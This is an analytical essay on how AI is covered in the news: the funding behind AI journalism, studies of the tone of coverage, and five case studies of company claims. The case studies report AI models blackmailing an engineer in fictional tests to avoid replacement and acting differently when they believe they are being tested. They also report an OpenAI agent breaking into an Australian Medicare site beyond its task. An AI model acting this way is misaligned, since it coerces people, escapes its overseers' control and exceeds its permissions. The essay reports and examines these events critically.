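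Leamer may have known about money that OpenAI denies giving, or he may have been speaking loosely and counting Brockman's donation as OpenAI's. By the end of 2025, Leading the Future had given $500,000 to Leamer's group, Build American AI, so some of Brockman's money could have reached it without OpenAI paying anything. Only financial records could settle this, and the group doesn't have to disclose its donors.

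Whoever paid for Acutus got very little for the money, since far more people have probably read about the site than read its articles. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it, two of them written or shared by Novus's president. Google searches turned up almost nothing beyond the site. Acutus offered its articles free to other publishers and included files to help AI models read them, so its claims could have reached people through chatbots, but there is no evidence that they did. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) reported in August that the site had published nothing since its exposure.

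Its one clear success was getting real people to talk. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, answered questions for an article on hiring and later wrote that he was pleased to share his thoughts with "a number of independent journalists".

### Money on the other side

Much of the reporting on Build American AI comes from Transformer, a publication with a stake in the argument. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* says that Transformer is a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving manages the philanthropy of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long funded work on the dangers of AI. Transformer says its funders have no say in what it covers. Its findings about Build American AI rest on evidence that others can examine,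 such as advertising data from Google and Meta.

Some of the political money supporting stricter AI rules comes from an AI company. Public First Action, which favours stronger regulation, presents its campaign as a fight against "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor in early 2026 was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion, as Transformer pointed out. Describing the spending as a contest between the industry and its critics is therefore misleading. Anthropic may sincerely want tougher rules, and it may also benefit from rules that are harder for its rivals to meet. Such donations mainly pay for political campaigning, so they affect news coverage indirectly at most.

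The Tarbell Center pays early-career journalists to spend several months reporting on AI at outlets such as NBC News, Bloomberg, Time, The Verge and the Los Angeles Times. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. Coefficient Giving is the center's largest donor. Others include the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of AI, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Those two each gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

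This funding became a public dispute after a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported in autumn 2025 that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. Tani (2025) reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid the reporter, but not about the story's accuracy. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article.

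Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Semafor that the center keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and its fellows' work and never directs coverage, assignments or angles. He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's owner, Vox Media, said that fellows answer to editors at the host newsroom. OpenAI declined to comment.

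OpenAI's complaint gave readers no reason to think the story was wrong. But an organisation with an interest in the story paid part of the reporter's salary, and NBC should have told readers this before OpenAI asked. If a journalist on a fellowship funded by OpenAI had written about threats against OpenAI, NBC would surely have expected a disclosure.

The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* tried to show that the funding affected coverage. It reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. Other stories covered deepfakes, cheating, chatbots and self-harm, and data centres' electricity use. The Examiner gives no count, and most of these are subjects that any technology reporter might choose. It acknowledges that a handful of the articles described benefits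 of AI. Tani notes that some fellows' work has been positive about AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

A funder could still influence the news without suggesting stories. Tarbell makes AI reporting cheaper for a newsroom by paying a reporter's salary, much as a company briefing makes a launch easier to cover. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow arrived. An editor who is losing staff but has a free AI reporter will probably run more stories about AI. Tarbell also chooses its fellows. It says it judges applicants on journalistic skill and understanding of AI, not on their opinions, but its funders and mission may attract more applicants who already worry about the technology.

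Coverage could therefore change even if Crosson's firewall works exactly as he describes and OpenAI keeps its promise to TBPN. Similarly, a newspaper that gave its advertisers' recalls less space may have done so without being told to. The cases differ because a Tarbell fellow's editor works for the host newsroom and can reject a weak story, whereas TBPN's hosts work for one of the companies they cover.

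Tani argued that editors should think twice about taking reporters paid for by a group with an ideological point of view. His employer, Semafor, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He asked a leading thinker on nonprofit media ethics for an opinion, but the expert had ties to one of the organisations involved and declined to comment.

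The fellowships would be easier to study than most of these payments, because the fellows' names and articles are public. Researchers could compare a fellow's stories with those by staff reporters covering AI at the same outlet in the same months, coding them for topic, sources and tone without knowing who wrote each one. They would need to account for other payments to the same newsroom. Time and Vox Media, for example, have hosted Tarbell fellows and also license content to OpenAI.

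## Is AI coverage too favourable or too alarmed?

People complain both that news coverage is too favourable to AI, as might be expected if AI companies were steering the press, and that it is too alarmed, as might be expected if their critics were. Researchers have tested these complaints mostly by measuring the tone of AI news and counting the dangers it mentions. Older studies found largely favourable coverage. Recent ones find more caution in North America, but much less discussion of human extinction than some critics of the press describe.

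### What the older studies found

The case that coverage is too favourable rests largely on older studies. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies of AI in the news, most of which reported a strong increase in coverage and "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Economic framing means treating AI chiefly as a matter of investment, markets and productivity. Nielsen cited this review and other mostly older studies to answer the complaint that the press is hostile. In a newer review, Sanguinetti (2025) still found mostly positive and speculative portrayals with an economic focus, though critical and ethical perspectives were becoming more prominent as more people adopted AI.

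Coverage that is "largely positive" overall can vary widely between newspapers. Vicsek and colleagues coded 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of them, and costs outweighed benefits in 37%. But the Wall Street Journal was positive about twice as often as it was negative (58% against 27%), while the Washington Post was nearly the reverse (29% against 50%). The New York Times was between the two and slightly negative. Someone could therefore portray the American press as favourable or hostile to AI by choosing which newspaper to cite.

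People now tend to forget that the most common complaint, made in 53% of all the articles, was that AI didn't work very well. Only five of the 208 mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity. An article about a clumsy chatbot and one about an unstoppable superintelligence both count as negative, although they make nearly opposite claims about what AI can do.

The largest count of tone in news about generative AI looks even more favourable, partly because it includes press releases. In *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, Xian, Li and colleagues (2024) used software to rate the tone of 24,827 English-language articles from January 2018 to November 2023. The software rated 66% as neutral and 28% as positive, which leaves about 6% negative. But 12% of the sample came from two distributors of company press releases, PR Newswire (1,921 articles) and Business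 Wire (1,155). Xian and colleagues suggest that press releases may explain why their category of local and specialist American outlets was more positive than the national press.

The releases can't explain the whole result. Even if all of them were positive, removing them would cut the positive share only from 28% to roughly 18%, still well above the negative share. The software is a bigger worry. Its developers had tuned it on social media posts, and it classified about 74% of test tweets correctly. It could easily classify a soberly written article about a dangerous model as neutral.

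### Are North American newspapers unusually negative about AI?

A more recent large comparison suggests the opposite. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman analysed 12,924 articles from twelve English-language newspapers and broadcasters in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000, a thousand from each region, came from the same search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" but were mainly about something else.

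Piper and Pearman looked for the lesson in each article, which they call its story moral. They gave every article to two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked each to state the moral in one sentence and then give up to three keywords for it. Because small changes in wording can change a model's answer, they wrote eight versions of the instructions and picked one at random for each article. They then classed thirteen keywords, such as "risk", "ethics" and "accountability", as signs of caution, and ten others, such as "progress" and "efficiency", as signs of innovation. The models also labelled each story positive, neutral or negative.

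North American stories had more morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias than stories from the other regions, and fewer about development, prosperity and cooperation. They were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral. The gap fell to 5.0 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for sentiment, and stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they dropped any one newspaper.

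To see what the adjustment does, suppose that 80% of negative stories and 40% of other stories end with a cautionary moral everywhere in the world. If 30 of every 100 North American stories are negative, 52 of the 100 will be cautionary (24 negative ones and 28 others). If only 10 of every 100 stories elsewhere are negative, 44 will be cautionary (8 negative ones and 36 others). The eight-point gap exists only because North American outlets publish a larger share of negative stories, and it disappears when researchers compare negative stories and other stories separately.

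North American newspapers print a larger share of negative stories than newspapers in the study's other regions, both about AI and about other subjects. The study estimates that 33.1% of their AI stories were negative, compared with 40.8% of their other stories. In the other regions, the figures were between 12.8% and 14.7% for AI and between 14.9% and 24.5% for other subjects. Piper and Pearman conclude that the caution mostly reflects a general habit of North American journalism and much less a special fear of AI. By these estimates, American and Canadian papers were less negative about AI than about other subjects in the sample, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reporters single out the industry.

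The conclusion is reasonable, but the fall from 15.1 to 5.0 is weaker support for it than it looks. The sentiment question asked the models how the story portrayed AI, not what the article's general mood was. Stories that portray AI negatively are very often the same ones that teach caution about it, so adjusting for sentiment also removes a good part of the caution. The remaining five points may therefore understate how much of the caution is about AI in particular.

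The comparison with other news is better evidence, though it relies on the same odd question, since the models had to judge how AI was portrayed in articles that weren't about AI. Those articles also weren't an ordinary sample of the news, because they all contained the search terms, sometimes only in a name like Air India.

The keyword list also defines caution broadly. It includes "trust", "security" and "responsibility", so a positive story about a bank's trustworthy new chatbot could count as cautionary. Human raters found 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, but the two models' keyword rankings agreed only weakly to moderately.

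Coverage in the rest of the world is not a neutral baseline either. One of the two papers representing China is China Daily, which the Chinese state owns, so a newspaper can be more negative than China Daily and still be fair. The sample also ends on 9 September 2024, so it covers the arrival of ChatGPT and the arguments of 2023 but none of the launches of 2026, when developers themselves began classing their models as critical risks.

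### Which dangers does the news cover?

An overall tone score can't show which harms alarming stories describe. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined these harms in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, using English-language news from 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find the 16,312 of 42,853 articles that reported some harm or risk from AI, and to sort the harms into categories.

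Of the articles that mentioned harm from AI, 50.6% dealt with harms to society, mainly economic damage and the use of AI to deceive people, especially in politics. Another 32.9% dealt with legal and rights-related problems such as privacy and discrimination. Existential risk, which covered human extinction and loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24%, and environmental damage in 1.86%. An article could count in several categories. Existential risk appeared in just under 3% of all the articles collected, including those that mentioned no harm.

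Allaham and colleagues take this as a sign that news coverage focuses more on harms people can already see than on what public figures say about superintelligence. The figures are approximate, because GPT-4o's categories often differed from the human coders' and because paywalls and missing pages kept about three quarters of the articles out of the sample. Still, the classification would have to be very wrong for extinction to dominate the coverage.

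In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), the same three researchers compared six countries more closely over the same months, using a different list of risks. Among articles reporting harms, 44.6% in South Africa covered socioeconomic and environmental risks, compared with 37.3% in the United States and 25.1% in Israel. Misuse by malicious people got the most attention in Australia (38.6%) and the least in the United States (31.1%). The least-covered category overall, at 9.3%, was problems in people's relationship with AI, such as relying on it too much or losing control of their own decisions.

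Coverage also varied with politics. The researchers grouped US outlets by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that judges how far left or right a news source leans.

| Risk | Share of right-leaning outlets' articles on AI harms | Share of left-leaning outlets' articles on AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 43.1% | 36.2% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 36.1% | 24.9% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 25.7% | 36.7% |
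| Misinformation | 20.8% | 21.6% |

Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but many of them meant discrimination against conservatives. They covered fears that the government would "make AI woke" and Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets covered mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. On AI safety, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break, while right-leaning ones wrote about machines annihilating humankind. In the 27-country data, existential risk was also somewhat more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

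Only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from the right-leaning group, so a few busy websites may account for much of the pattern. Still, two Americans who both say that the press is alarmed about AI could be thinking of coverage of entirely different risks.

### The "AI panic"

Nirit Weiss-Blatt has made the fullest case that coverage is too alarmed. Her argument, set out in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, begins with readers' appetite for frightening stories. Microsoft's chief technology officer said that a reporter's story about a disturbing conversation with the company's Bing chatbot was one of the most-read in the history of the New York Times. A Guardian writer posted that an article on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. Editors therefore have a reason to print frightening stories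 whatever companies or campaigners do.

She then argues that a well-funded network of two overlapping movements keeps them supplied. The rationalists formed around online forums devoted to better reasoning, and effective altruism tries to direct charity to wherever it does the most good. In *2023*, Techdirt's review of the year, she put their spending on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars. The money supported groups such as the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public statement in May 2023 comparing the danger of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She says reporters quote these groups without telling readers who funds them or what they believe. She asks journalists to include this background, not to dismiss the warnings.

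That request is fair. NBC did not disclose who was helping to pay its AI reporter, which is the kind of omission she means. Her article concentrates on the pessimists, but the same questions apply equally to an executive who promises that AI will cure cancer.

Her larger claim, that extinction talk "took over" media coverage in 2023, has less support. Campaigners had the money to supply warnings, but ChatGPT had just made AI the biggest technology story in years, and editors might have wanted those warnings anyway. Her main statistic is that just 13% of the British headlines analysed from early 2023 were about helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. The other 87% weren't necessarily alarming, since a headline about a new product or a lawsuit may be neutral. Nielsen conceded that early research on British headlines matched her concerns more closely than the older studies did, but he described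 those headlines as swinging between promise and danger.

The 7% figure for existential risk also counts against her claim, though not decisively. It is an average over 34 months, so it could obscure a burst of coverage in the spring and summer of 2023. It also gives a short item on a local news site the same weight as Time's "THE END OF HUMANITY" cover from that June. A monthly count weighted by readership would test her claim more fairly. She thinks more people have since come to treat AI as an opportunity.

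The related complaint about "killer robots" has little support in Germany, at least for images. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from AI articles published in six print titles in 2019 and in 2022–23. The dominant subject was people, not robots.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit think the argument about hype and panic overlooks a shared assumption that AI is unavoidable. They studied the New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that all three papers made this assumption, treated AI's consequences as uncertain, and often compared it to nuclear weapons or climate change. Magalhães argues that this serves the big technology companies, because readers who believe AI can't be stopped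 won't ask whether it should be. He would like more space for people who oppose it outright. Whether opponents deserve more space is partly a political judgment, but he is right that alarmed coverage can still rest on the industry's main premise.

### How companies can be behind frightening news

Vicsek and colleagues found that news articles were more often favourable when their sources had a stake in the AI product described. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that cited only such sources, compared with 12% of those that cited no such sources. But 21% of the articles that cited only interested sources still focused mainly on drawbacks, usually because the journalist added their own criticism. That share was 38% at the New York Times and 7% at the Wall Street Journal.

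Executives also raise the alarm themselves. The New York Times reported the May 2023 statement under the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn". Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A researcher counting sources would correctly record that story as industry-led, and a researcher measuring tone would correctly record it as negative. Weiss-Blatt would point out, also correctly, that a group funded by effective altruists had organised the statement.

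The line between the industry and those who fear it is blurry. In Freethink, Weiss-Blatt quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, claiming that the forum's ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He was boasting, but if he is even partly right, some executives give warnings because they believe them.

A warning can also work as advertising, since calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful. Vicsek and colleagues use the term "doomsday hype" for predictions of catastrophe that rest on very high expectations of what AI will be able to do. A sincere executive and a cynical one might use the same words, so readers can't tell from a story's tone whether the executive is sincere.

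People can disagree about which way a single work leans. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) accuses a documentary on AI of absorbing the panic instead of investigating it. It also quotes a reviewer who thought the film's first half, which gave so much time to extreme predictions in both directions, was more like "an overlong advertisement for the technology".

### Why tone cannot show bias

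Suppose a company releases ten AI products and independent tests later show that seven of them don't work. A newspaper that ran five positive reviews and five negative ones would look balanced, but it must have praised at least two products that failed. A newspaper that ran three positive reviews and seven negative ones would look hostile, but every review could be right. It could also have criticised all three working products and praised three that failed, in which case six of its ten reviews would be wrong even though its share of negative reviews matched the share of failed products.

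Measures of tone record only the proportion of coverage that is favourable or cautionary. To call coverage biased, a researcher also needs to know what an accurate story would have reported, and none of the studies of tone had such a standard. They can show that North American papers are more cautionary than Indian ones, but not which are closer to the truth. Nobody can judge whether 7% is too much or too little attention for extinction without some view of how likely extinction is, and experts disagree enormously about that. Weiss-Blatt's charge of false balance has the same problem. She argues that the film gave both sides equal weight when the evidence overwhelmingly favoured one, but the two sides don't agree on what counts as evidence about the future.

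Narrower claims can often be checked against a standard. In the same review, Weiss-Blatt points out that Karen Hao had to correct a figure for water use in *Empire of AI* that was off by a factor of 4,500. Anyone could check that figure against the records, and the correction matters a great deal to a reader who wants to know how much water data centres use. But a researcher coding the passage for tone would have marked it as negative both before and after the correction.

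## How well do company claims about capability and danger hold up after the headlines?

This section compares what a company announced, what reporters first wrote and what outsiders later found in five well-known cases from 2025 and 2026. Two concern capability, two concern danger, and in the last one OpenAI stayed silent for months. Cases often become well known because something went wrong, so these five show how errors arise but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

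### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, lists them on a website as solved or open, where "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems.

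The claim became stronger as colleagues repeated it. The first post was fairly modest, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The OpenAI mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved" and added that the problems had been open for decades. Sherwood News reported that he deleted his post and told critics he had misunderstood Sellke's. The Decoder more strongly criticized Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, who knew what GPT-5 had done and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

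A reporter could have checked the claim with one message to Bloom, but nobody needed to because he corrected it in public. Bubeck's post had about 100,000 views, and the objections came within hours, according to Marcus. The error spread through social media. All of these outlets told readers that the claim was wrong, so their stories mostly spread the correction.

OpenAI later made a much more modest claim. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney listed ten problems whose published solutions they had found, ten more with partial progress in the literature, and one with a misprint in its statement. This was still useful work. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature.

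The sceptical reading of the episode was soon out of date, though. Nusca called GPT-5 a better search engine and not the next Gauss, which was fair in October 2025. On 4 January 2026 two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Erdős problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that a search found no earlier solution. People outside the companies, with no product to sell, also mistook an existing solution for a new one. Ten days before the 728 result, Barreto had announced a solution to another problem, and within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

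OpenAI consulted experts before announcing its next big claim, instead of hearing from one afterwards. In May 2026, it announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and published a companion paper in which nine leading mathematicians discussed the proof. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended a human-written version to a top journal "without any hesitation", as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts.

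Readers can't tell from a correct proof how often a model succeeds. The mathematician Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture that "successes are announced and failures are not". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, responded by fixing the list of problems in advance. They gave five AI models 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for difficulty and interest, with one attempt and up to $300 for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. The test is deliberately harsh, since a model gets no credit for a correct argument unless it also writes it in a form a computer can check.

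Companies can disclose how many problems a model attempted. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had tried. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 42% of the results came with a complete computer-checked proof, and OpenAI withdrew three within days. A news story that gave only the 372 figure would have been accurate but would have told readers much less about the model.

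### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that the equations can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some point.

Reporters had better evidence for OpenAI's claim of a math breakthrough than for almost any other AI announcement. OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step. Howlett wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that this "all but guarantees its correctness". People must still confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, which is far less work than checking the proof. Reporters had only OpenAI's word for how the proof was produced.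 The company said that its agents needed 88 hours and that the effort cost millions of dollars.

One first-day mistake went against OpenAI, which shows that sceptical reporters on deadline can fall behind events too. The Next Web reported in its headline that nobody had seen the proof, but the story appears to have gone up almost three hours after OpenAI posted a link to the paper on X, judging by the copy of the thread in Code Newsletter.

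Some reports also left out an important condition of OpenAI's proof, which shows that the equations blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The prize rules allow such a force, so the result counts, but Mills (2026) didn't mention the force in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. In November 2026, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force. Tao described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

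The force is also central to the argument over credit. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach, and Buckmaster and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had been using it on related equations and putting their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster published a statement alleging that the company had adopted their method after hearing about their progress.

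OpenAI doesn't dispute the timing. In an account quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the company said it began on 1 September after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. But Bubeck told reporters, "We did not use their prompt or models or proof". On the same day, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later denied that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could have influenced the model, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

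Buckmaster and Bubeck also have a personal dispute over authorship. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge removed as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. Bubeck says he "never ever" asked for Alpöge's name to come off Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing who might rewrite OpenAI's proof, and he said things would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

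Anyone with a computer and enough patience can check the proof, but outsiders can't inspect the model's training data or the conversations that led OpenAI to start the work. Mills and Howlett both reasonably put the dispute in their headlines on the first day. Buckmaster was able to influence the coverage with only a statement and a social media account, which shows that a company can't always control the story, even with a press call and a historic result.

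### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card that described a test in which the model played an office assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and sharing Claude's values.

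The card also explained that the researchers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. With more options, Claude strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The 84% is therefore the share of runs that ended in blackmail in one artificial situation, and ordinary users can infer almost nothing from it about their own chance of being blackmailed.

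TechCrunch's headline was *Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline*, and the BBC's was *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. Neither mentions that this happened in a test, set at a fictional company, where the model had few alternatives, and the present tense makes the behaviour sound like a habit. Both articles gave the main conditions further down, but many people see only the headline.

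Reporters could read the card that day, but they couldn't rerun the test because they didn't have the exact emails and instructions. A month later, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. They also released their code. Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek also used blackmail, most of them in at least 79% of runs in the main comparison. The early headlines had made a widespread weakness look specific to Claude.

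The same study gave a reason for caution about what such tests measure. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The researchers knew of no such case in real use. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) that work on AI scheming relies too heavily on striking anecdotes and often lacks proper control conditions. It is still worth reporting that a model can choose blackmail when researchers leave it no other way to survive, and a headline limited to that claim would have been more careful.

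### Claude Mythos Preview and the charge of marketing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The company said the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that attackers could misuse this ability. It gave access to a group of large technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems first.

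Reporters could confirm very little of this on the first day. Anthropic described a few flaws that developers had already fixed, one 27 years old, and outside experts could examine those. But it withheld details of the rest, over 99% of the total, because publishing them would have helped attackers. That was responsible, but it meant nobody could check the most impressive number in the announcement.

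Critics soon called the announcement marketing, or "fear-based marketing" in the words of OpenAI's Sam Altman. The argument is that a company that says its product is too dangerous to sell gets worldwide attention, and the few customers it admits feel privileged. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to limit access if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The security firm AISLE added a technical objection. It gave small, freely available models the relevant code for some of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, and they detected many of them. But AISLE had already picked out the right piece of code, which is much of the work, and it sells a competing service.

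The best early check came from the UK AI Security Institute, which published its own tests within a week. One test simulates a 32-step attack to take over a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16. The institute warned that its network had no active defenders, so it couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target.

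These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was a real advance, but not the scarier stories that it could break into anything. They also can't confirm that it found thousands of flaws. Mozilla supplied some evidence on that point later in April, when it said a new version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of holes in its own browser.

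Later models made the "marketing" explanation harder to defend. In December 2026 the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network in every completed run, although again no one was defending it. By then OpenAI had also held back models of its own. Even if Altman was right about Anthropic's motives, his remark could have misled anyone who took it to mean that the danger was invented.

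Unlike Bloom, who needed no permission to correct Weil, the institute can test an unreleased model only if the company lets it. This gives the company some control over who checks its claims and when.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, the agent found a way into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public material. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

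The public learned of the breach on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. The delay has three parts:

- For 54 days there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI had noticed. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs.
- For another 29 days OpenAI knew and didn't tell Australia. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for security tips from the public.
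- For the last 14 days the government knew, or at least had the email. Staff opened it almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office didn't hear for nine days.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, three weeks after its security team recorded that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government system and a week before the company told Australia. Nothing shows that Astra was the model involved. But a reporter at the launch would surely have wanted to ask about the breach, and could not have known about it. The acting prime minister, Richard Marles, also met Altman that month and said that Altman didn't mention the breach, according to Guardian reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

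OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, though it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had some reason to avoid alarming a government with half-understood evidence. But the email it eventually sent was five paragraphs long and offered a briefing for the details, and it could have sent something similar in August.

When the story broke, reporters had to rely on two organisations that each had to explain their own conduct. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's disclosure and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's criticism of OpenAI. The Guardian reported early on that Services Australia checked the inbox only once a day and didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The documents released in November gave the remaining details, including staff worries that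 OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, which shows that governments also manage the timing of bad news.

Some of the story still rests on OpenAI's word. Services Australia's security team confirmed that the vulnerability existed, but the assurance that there was no evidence of access to patient records or personal information came from OpenAI's own review.

### Do companies exaggerate danger or play it down?

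Altman's complaint about Mythos and Albanese's complaint about Medicare suggest opposite problems with how companies describe danger. If companies exaggerate danger to advertise their power, outside tests should find the warnings inflated. If they play it down, outsiders should keep finding problems the companies had minimised or hidden.

The evidence for exaggeration is weak in these cases. The UK institute's tests broadly supported Anthropic's warning about Mythos. Researchers also saw blackmail when they tried similar scenarios on other models, and the card stated the conditions that made the original result less frightening. That result also seems a poor advertisement, since few businesses want an assistant that might threaten their staff, although it could have made Claude look clever and Anthropic look honest. Even if a company makes a claim for marketing reasons, readers still need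 to know whether it is right.

The Medicare case is better evidence of a company playing down danger, but OpenAI didn't try to hide every danger. It found the breach itself and reported it when it might have kept quiet. By mid-October 2026 it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It also told reporters at Astra's launch that the model was harder to monitor.

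A more modest explanation fits all three danger cases. The companies quickly published dangers they had found in controlled tests, but OpenAI was slow to disclose one that had already affected somebody else. Test results harm nobody, and they are due when the model is released because the system card comes out with it. A real breach brings lawyers, an angry government and questions about whether the company is in control of its product. Readers who relied on system cards would therefore learn much less about actual incidents than about possible dangers, and learn it much later.

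This pattern comes from three cases. Anthropic made the two quick disclosures and OpenAI made the slow one, so the difference may be between companies rather than kinds of danger. The sample also can't include incidents that companies never disclosed, and if any exist, these cases make companies look more open than they are.

| Claim | What reporters could verify on the first day | What first reports left out | What was later established |
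|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems (October 2025) | The meaning of "open", by asking Bloom | Little, since most reports followed his correction | GPT-5 had found existing solutions; later models solved open problems |
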